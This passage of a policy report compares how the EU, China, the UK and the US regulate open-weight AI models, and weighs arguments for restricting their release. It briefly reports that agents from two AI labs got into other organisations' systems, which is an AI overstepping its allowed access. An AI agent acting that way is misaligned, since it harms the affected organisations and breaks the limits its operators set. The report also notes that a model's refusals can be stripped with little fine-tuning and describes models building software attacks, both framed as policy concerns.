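Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. As with California's law, the duties on theft and incidents achieve much less once the weights are public.

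### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can become the provider of the modified version, but this is rare. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at modifications that use more than one third of the original model's training computation.

A customer often can't know that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines set fixed thresholds for such cases. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

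Suppose a Dutch bank fine-tunes K3 on a billion tokens of its own documents:

6 × 104 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The bank would have to do more than 5,000 times as much training to reach 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 5.3 trillion tokens and about 3.7 years on 16 B200s running at 40% of their top speed. A hospital that fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would use 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/170 of the lower threshold. A software company that does heavy reinforcement learning on a Chinese base model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, could more plausibly reach a threshold.

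This test works well for sparing ordinary customers, but computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can remove K3's refusals with very little training and publish the modified model. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could perhaps argue that removing the refusals does, but a developer reading the guidelines would reasonably expect not to be covered.

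### What is enforceable in December 2026

Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, access models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

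The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Its main effect on operators is to delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and some not until 2028.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
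|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Enforceable |
| Technical documentation | The same, except for qualifying open-source models | Enforceable |
| Risk assessment and incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Enforceable |
| Telling people about AI interactions and some AI-made content | Companies that supply or use certain AI systems | In force since August 2026 |
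| Rules for high-risk uses | Companies that supply or use those systems | Delayed to December 2027 or 2028 |

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to R1 and the original Kimi K2, but not to K3 or GLM-5.3.

The delay to the high-risk rules also postpones a record-keeping duty that would cover private servers. Once the rules apply, a company that uses a private copy of K3 to rank job applicants will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. It will not have to do so if it uses K3 to write code, even though writing code is closer to the hacking skills that worry governments most.

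Supervision will also be split between the AI Office and national authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone is responsible for an AI system when the same provider or group made both the system and its underlying model. If a hospital builds its own system on K3, national authorities would normally supervise the system while the AI Office deals with Moonshot.

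### Has the AI Office acted on a Chinese open-weight model?

There is no public report that the AI Office has taken any step against the developer of a Chinese open-weight model, whether or not the model is hosted in Europe. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not say which companies received them, so the recipients could include a Chinese company.

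The known cases involve American labs. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got into other organisations' systems during the summer. The two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

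A decision against Moonshot would be harder to enforce. A non-EU provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU if its model poses systemic risk, but a company with no European assets could ignore a fine. An order to withdraw K3 might persuade European hosts to stop offering it, though every downloaded copy would keep working.

Because K3's weights are open, the AI Office can download the model and test it without Moonshot's help, though it would need the hardware and the people. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

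European companies would also object to losing the models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) describes European firms moving work to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and because Washington cut off Fable 5 in June. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software. The article also notes that no Chinese model developer had joined the roughly 190 organisations that signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-made content. A developer can follow the underlying rules without signing, so the missing signatures are only weak evidence about compliance.

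Moonshot could also try to escape the Act by changing its licence to exclude the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that then built K3 into a product for the EU market would become the model's provider. The company would take on duties it could hardly meet, such as summarising training data it has never seen.

### China's rules on public services

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

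A hospital in Chengdu that runs K3 to summarise patient notes therefore doesn't have to file anything under these rules, though China's general laws on data and cybersecurity still apply to its private server. If the hospital puts the same model on its website to answer patients' questions, it is offering a public service and may have to file. A bank in Singapore running K3 is outside these rules.

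China's labelling rules of September 2025 have a similar gap. They require AI services to put visible labels on some generated content and hidden labels in the file metadata, and they require social media platforms to check for both. They don't cover a private server that only handles internal documents, but an employee who posts the model's output on a Chinese platform has to declare that AI made it. Because the rules reach private models mainly when their output becomes public, they help against fake news but not against hacking.

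These rules largely leave the publication of weights unregulated. That began to change in October 2026, when Beijing proposed an export list, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners had long been downloading both companies' models, so the registration gave them no new access, but it did establish that the state can record an open release in advance.

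### Why Beijing supports open weights

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi turned next to security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these with open source, though many people took his speech as a promise to keep releasing models.

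*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons for China's support for open-weight models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to published weights without the developer's help.

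Beijing also has reason to support open-weight models because ministries, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on their own premises and fine-tune them on classified data. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its developer could still cut off the service. Beijing therefore sees private servers more as a security measure than as a gap in supervision, at least when Chinese institutions own them.

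An engineer at Zhipu also told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone has the hardware to run them at a scale that would threaten China. But a criminal group needs only enough hardware for its own attacks, which weakens this argument.

State support has been substantial, but according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), it is not guaranteed to continue. Chinese companies also differ in which models they release openly. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but not Qwen 3 Max.

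### The turn towards tighter control

Chinese legal scholars have argued for a tiered system for open-source technology. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that basic technology should need only a filing. Frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish anything that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing weights that someone could use to make components of biological or chemical weapons or to find flaws in software.

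Read literally, Huang's second category would have blocked GLM-5.3, because Z.ai trained it to find software flaws. It might also have blocked K3.1 Pro, which gained the skill during general training. A regulator would have to set a threshold for this ability. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some of these judgments may be wrong.

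Chinese officials have considered stricter controls than a filing system. In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

The most detailed Chinese method for drawing such lines is the framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It sets a yellow line below each red line as an early warning. Developers can proceed with a model below the yellow line if they take routine precautions. Between the two lines, they should add safeguards and restrict access, and above the red line they should stop deployment and perhaps development. Applied strictly, the requirements for the middle zone would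 prevent most open releases, since nobody can restrict access to a published model. The framework has no legal force, but DeepSeek borrowed its red lines for its December policy.

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If those standards cover model releases as well as public services, they could become China's first domestic safety test for publishing weights. The tiers remain a proposal. K3.1 Pro's weights came out two days after the announcement.

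### Testing and cyber defence in the United Kingdom

The UK relies on testing by AISI, a government body that cannot license models or block their release. Developers of closed models cooperate voluntarily, and AISI can study published models without permission. In the American debate, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) uses AISI's July estimate of the lag in cyber skills to argue for safer American open models.

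AISI can test models but has no power to license them. It could tell Moonshot, the public and British companies what K3 can do, but it could not have made Moonshot delay the model's release.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By the end of 2025, ministers had not published a bill. In March 2025 Lord Holmes reintroduced a bill in the House of Lords that would create an AI authority, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

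The UK government has moved faster on cyber defence. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Both would have to send regulators an initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. The bill applies whether or not the attacker used AI, so officials could act without first identifying the model behind an attack.

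In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attacks on it. The government's basic certification scheme, Cyber Essentials, requires organisations to install important security updates within 14 days. GLM-5.3 needed at most 48 hours to attack each Firefox version in Epoch AI's experiment, so a company could meet that deadline and still be exposed for 12 days.

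### Bans on DeepSeek outside the United States

Most national bans on DeepSeek target the company's app or online service. The Atlantic Council points out that the measures in Germany, Italy and Australia all respond to the app sending what users type to China. A German data-protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, and Australia barred it from government devices. A company that runs R1 on its own server in Munich sends no data to China and can keep using the model.

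The Czech ban of July 2025 stops state bodies from using DeepSeek's products, but the country's cybersecurity agency explicitly exempted open models that run locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers, provided the code is open to review. Australia's order is harder to interpret because it covers "products" as well as applications and web services, so an official there would be wise to ask before installing R1 on a government server.

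The Czech approach fits the privacy problem well. It doesn't deal with insecure code or political bias, which CrowdStrike found in R1's weights.

### Governments that build on open weights

Many governments want AI that another country can't switch off. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Most concern data centres and other infrastructure. Among the projects that build a model and disclose what it is based on, most fine-tune a foreign open-weight model.

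Three fifths of those foreign base models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Alibaba's Qwen appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. These models are far behind the frontier but can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

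Governments usually release the weights of their sovereign AI models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reviewed 50 projects and found that 37 had released their weights, 26 of them under permissive licences, and only three were clearly closed.

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 strengthened the case for independence. Virkkunen said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats both as responses to the order, though Rio, like Z.ai, must have started work on its model earlier.

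### What happens if the releases stop

Countries that build on Chinese weights may have exchanged one dependency for another. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS raised this concern in October in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describing Beijing's draft export controls as a potential shift away from open release. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that a halt to open releases could hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than China's own AI industry. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the releases but isn't doing so now.

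A halt would be much less disruptive than what Anthropic's customers experienced in June, because existing copies would keep working. Singapore's engineers could keep fine-tuning their Qwen-based model and fixing its flaws, but it would fall further behind until they switched to a different base model.

Lawfare compares the situation to Chinese telephone networks in Africa. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it couldn't do without. Changing a base model should be easier, because vLLM and similar programs run models from many developers. But a government that switched would still have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, and it might also depend on Chinese chips or cloud services.

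The damage would also depend on what else people could download. Most national projects built on a foreign model could carry on with Llama, Gemma or Mistral's models. A company that needs the strongest coding model on its own servers would have a harder time, since Amazon's Ergo is weaker than K3.1 Pro. It would have to accept a weaker model, keep an ageing one or send its data to a closed model's vendor.

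### Who each system regulates

The table leaves out general laws on crime, data protection and contracts, which apply everywhere. It includes the United States for comparison.

| | Developer | Host | Operator using the model privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Copyright policy and training summary, plus risk duties above 10²⁵ operations | Disclosure duties if it offers a chatbot | Few duties until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, unless it retrains the model heavily |
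| China | Proposed export controls on new weights | Filing, security assessment and labelling for public services | Mostly exempt |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | No AI licence | No AI licence, though financial regulators expect firms to manage the risks |
| United States | State safety rules for the largest developers and a voluntary federal review | No general federal rule | Bans for some government bodies |

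## Should governments restrict the strongest open weights?

Almost nobody in the American debate openly calls for a ban on all open weights. People disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to block a particular release and whether Chinese models need separate rules. Most of the loudest participants are companies with money at stake, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### What people propose

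One group wants a danger threshold for releasing models. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei calls for mandatory tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). He doesn't say what would happen to a model that failed, but the tests would achieve little unless a government could stop its release. A Tech Policy Press article argues that any reason for supervising the safety controls of closed models also applies to open ones.

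Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, replies that the company just wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains that this suspicion arises because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, so Amodei's praise may soon apply to none of the strong ones. How many models a restriction would block depends heavily on where the threshold is set. GLM-5.3 can already build attacks on current versions of Firefox, so a strict limit on hacking might block most new frontier-class releases, while a limit on help with biological weapons might block very few.

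Supporters of limits on Chinese models talk more about theft and trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is generally hostile to restrictions but considers the trade argument more plausible than the others. Under trade law, a state-backed company that sells below cost to damage a foreign industry is dumping. The dumping argument applies even if Kimi K3 is safe, but it requires evidence about Moonshot's costs and state backing.

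Amodei opposes this kind of ban because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. CAISI and CrowdStrike both measured real weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so Brookings goes too far when it says that calls for restrictions cite security threats with little or no evidence. But a buyer can test for many of these weaknesses without a national ban.

Others would let developers publish weights freely and regulate how people use the models. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the government should stop rogue deployments in restricted countries, require transparency about serious security incidents and fund independent security research. Under its proposal, nobody would need federal permission to publish weights, and developers would not be liable indefinitely for what strangers build. The best argument for this approach is that developers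 can't foresee or control what those strangers do, most of whom do nothing harmful. Its main weakness is that investigators need records to enforce rules on use, and a private server may keep none.

Hedlin proposes that the government pay American labs to build safer open models. It would set criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to labs whose models met them, paying only on delivery and taking no shares in the labs. He wants tens of billions of dollars for this, well over a hundred times the public money in the Allen Institute's $152 million project. Government agencies would also favour secure American open models when buying, and closed labs could sell American developers the right to distil their models.

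A criminal can still choose the least safe model available, so a safer American one wouldn't stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3. Hedlin's plan would mainly help legitimate users, unless the new safety methods spread. He suggests sharing them with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but recommends waiting to restrict them until a small disaster shows the need, and using the time open models lag behind closed ones to prepare. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), looks for options between fully open and fully closed models.

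### The July open letter

On 24 July 2026, while officials were considering restrictions on K3, a group of technology companies published an open letter (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Lichtenberg (*Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, 2026) counted about 25 signers that day, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. By 3 August the letter had more than 270.

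The signers argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They call for more computing power for startups and researchers, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

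The letter accepts protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, though press reports often describe it as opposing regulation.

Most signers also have something to gain.

| Signers | Commercial interest in open weights |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA, AMD, Intel | They sell chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | They rent out computing power and sell access to open models |
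| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Modal | They host open-weight models |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They publish weights of their own |
| DoorDash, Siemens | They are customers, and benefit from low prices and a choice of models |

OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first signatories but signed within days. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

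The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026), citing five people close to the discussions, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators in Washington, "raising concerns" about Chinese open models, which falls short of asking for a ban. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, says OpenAI's allies were quietly pressing for restrictions while its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported open source. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework.

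Both companies face price pressure from Chinese models, but Amodei's concern about open models predates it. According to Tech Policy Press, he told Congress about three years ago that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path".

Nearly 200 startups separately asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would kill hundreds of companies (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They too have an obvious interest, but their appeal is also the most direct evidence of who a ban would hurt.

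### Legal protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes that American labs receive protection from antitrust law only if they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs want Congress to grant this protection so that they can cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so labs that jointly delayed a product could face a lawsuit.

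The proposal addresses a problem for developers, who can't plan around American open models because each release is voluntary and may be the last. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to serve the same American model, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

Offering labs an antitrust safe harbour in return for regular releases works only if they need the protection. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, reply that uncertainty about the law can deter legitimate cooperation, and they support a bill to remove that uncertainty. A lab could help settle this by naming a security project that its lawyers had stopped. If no lab can, the safe harbour is probably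 too weak an incentive for regular releases.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is easiest to understand when labs agree to slow the launch of new capabilities, because such an agreement could protect the public or only the labs' profits. Sharing information about fraudulent accounts carries much less of this risk.

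The proposal's aims on distillation also conflict. Labs would cooperate to stop rivals from copying their models through an API, then publish weights that anyone could copy without an account. Labs would probably release versions well behind their best, which might still be enough for most customers. Congress would have to decide what a lab must do if its model fails the risk evaluation. Otherwise, a lab could keep the legal protection for years without publishing anything.

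Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) would avoid the trade-off by requiring large labs to release small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest ones and trained in a similar way. Researchers could use these to study safety problems in the closed originals. The small models would carry less risk, but they wouldn't replace K3 for a company that needs a strong coding model.

### Can a ban reach copies people already have?

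A government can't realistically remove weights that people have already downloaded. K3's 1.56 TB of weights take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, so even with a day's notice of a ban, people would have time to get a copy. Scanning networks for the files wouldn't help much, because anyone can change them by fine-tuning or rounding the weights. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes the general point that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place".

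Supporters of restrictions can reply that a rule can work without reaching every copy. Most people who use K3 depend on hosting companies, which governments can identify and penalize. A ban on American hosts would therefore stop much of the ordinary use of K3 in the United States. It could also reduce Moonshot's income from large hosts.

Each side is right about a different goal. A ban on hosts could reduce American dependence on Chinese models and perhaps hurt their developers, but it would do much less about crime, because an attacker can rent servers abroad.

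Better evidence about how attackers run these models would help this debate. In several documented cases, the requests went through Hugging Face or DeepSeek's own API. If investigators keep finding this, opponents of regulation should accept that rules for hosts can stop some attacks. If seized computers mostly contain private copies of the models, supporters should stop calling a ban on hosts a security measure and defend it only on trade grounds.

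A rule that applies before publication avoids the problem of existing copies, but the rule must be in place and the tests finished before the weights go online.

### Does irreversibility justify caution before anyone is harmed?

A developer can still publish a model after a three-month delay, but can't take it back after publishing too early. This favours waiting whenever the delay is likely to reveal something important. If a delay costs users $100 million and has a 1% chance of preventing $20 billion of damage, it saves $200 million on average, twice what it costs. This supports a pause for testing much better than a permanent ban, because the cost of waiting keeps growing while less and less remains to be found.

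The signers of the July letter would have governments wait for demonstrated harm before restricting open weights. Astral Codex Ten defends a similar policy on political grounds. It argues that people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, and that AI will probably make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. On this view, a small attack would come first, and governments would then act.

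This argument is fairly persuasive for hacking. Criminals break into companies every day, so a sharp rise in attacks would show up quickly. Most of the damage is also recoverable.

The argument is weaker for biology, as the essay partly admits. Biological attacks are so rare that AI's help could grow from slight to enormous without anyone attempting one in the meantime. If serious attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and that growth takes one year, the chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Astral Codex Ten argues in reply that AI would probably make attempts more common. At two attempts a year, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−2), or about 14%, which is still high if the next attack could start a pandemic.

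A ban after the first attack would also leave the attacker's model available, along with any stronger one already published. Waiting is therefore safe only if people can tolerate the risks of the last model released before the ban.

The size of the biological risk is disputed. Amodei fears that models could help people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy even in the best case. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that an attacker still faces practical barriers of skill, materials and equipment, that DNA manufacturers can screen orders, and that closed models can provide much of the same written help.

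Researchers could narrow this disagreement with a laboratory trial that gives beginners a harmless task requiring similar skills. Half would use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the rest would have only ordinary web searches. If both groups failed equally often, Amodei would have less reason to want restrictions on current models. If the group using the model did far better, there would be less reason to rely on the practical barriers the Wilson Center cites. Until someone runs such a trial on the newest models, a short mandatory test for biological risk seems easier to justify than a general limit on hacking ability.

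### Who gains power if a few companies hold the best models?

Without strong open models, customers would depend on a few companies for prices, rules and continued access. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", and Astral Codex Ten compares people who own their models to free yeomen and everyone else to serfs. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June experienced this dependence, though the government made that decision.

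Testing rules could add to the concentration. David Sacks warns of regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety mostly keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but suggests it may suit a well-funded lab. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. A small developer would lose that exemption once it built a model too capable to qualify, so public funding for the tests would also be useful.

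Open weights also spread power less widely than is often claimed. Few people can afford to run K3, and fewer could train its successor. The researcher James Landay, quoted by Stanford HAI, says open weights answer the question "Can I run this?" but don't give people what they need to build the next model.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military dominance or repression. This danger is the same whether or not those models are open, so he would restrict chips and large-scale distillation instead of open weights.

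According to cloudmagazin (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open weights slow progress at the frontier because nobody will invest billions in a model if a free competitor soon matches it. Truth on the Market objects that Ball can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. Mozilla figures cited by Tech Policy Press suggest that open models do about a third of the work but earn only 4% of the revenue, so closed labs still collect nearly all of it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could also accept Ball's argument and support open weights because of it.

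Ball's case would be much stronger if closed labs cut their training budgets and blamed free competitors. Supporters of openness would have better evidence if prices rose or terms became stricter wherever strong open models disappeared. Researchers could look for these changes in sectors that stop using Chinese models, such as defence contracting.

### What can one country achieve while others publish?

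The Washington Examiner article argues that if the United States restricts American open models while China keeps distributing its own, countries that want control over their AI will build on the Chinese ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that fear of open models is already helping China gain ground. Beijing is trying to attract those countries. Lichtenberg reports that 29 of them, including Brazil and Indonesia, signed an agreement in July to set up a Shanghai-based AI cooperation organisation.

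The best American open models are currently weaker than K3.1 Pro, so a danger threshold set at K3.1 Pro's level would block few, if any, American releases and no Chinese ones. The rule would begin to matter if Hedlin's subsidies worked and an American lab was about to publish the strongest open model in the world.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limits on biological weapons because it would also be a victim. Hedlin argues that America would negotiate better if it had frontier open models of its own, because both governments would be giving up something similar. Otherwise, Beijing could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies.

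National measures, such as chip controls or the EU's duties on foreign developers, may still have some effect without a treaty. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers worldwide are publishing and adapting models.

China's actions would provide the clearest test. Critics of national rules would have to take joint limits more seriously if a Chinese lab withheld a valuable model because it had failed a safety test, or if Beijing used its proposed export controls to stop a dangerous release. A US rule would have achieved very little if it blocked an American release and a Chinese lab published an equally capable model a few weeks later.
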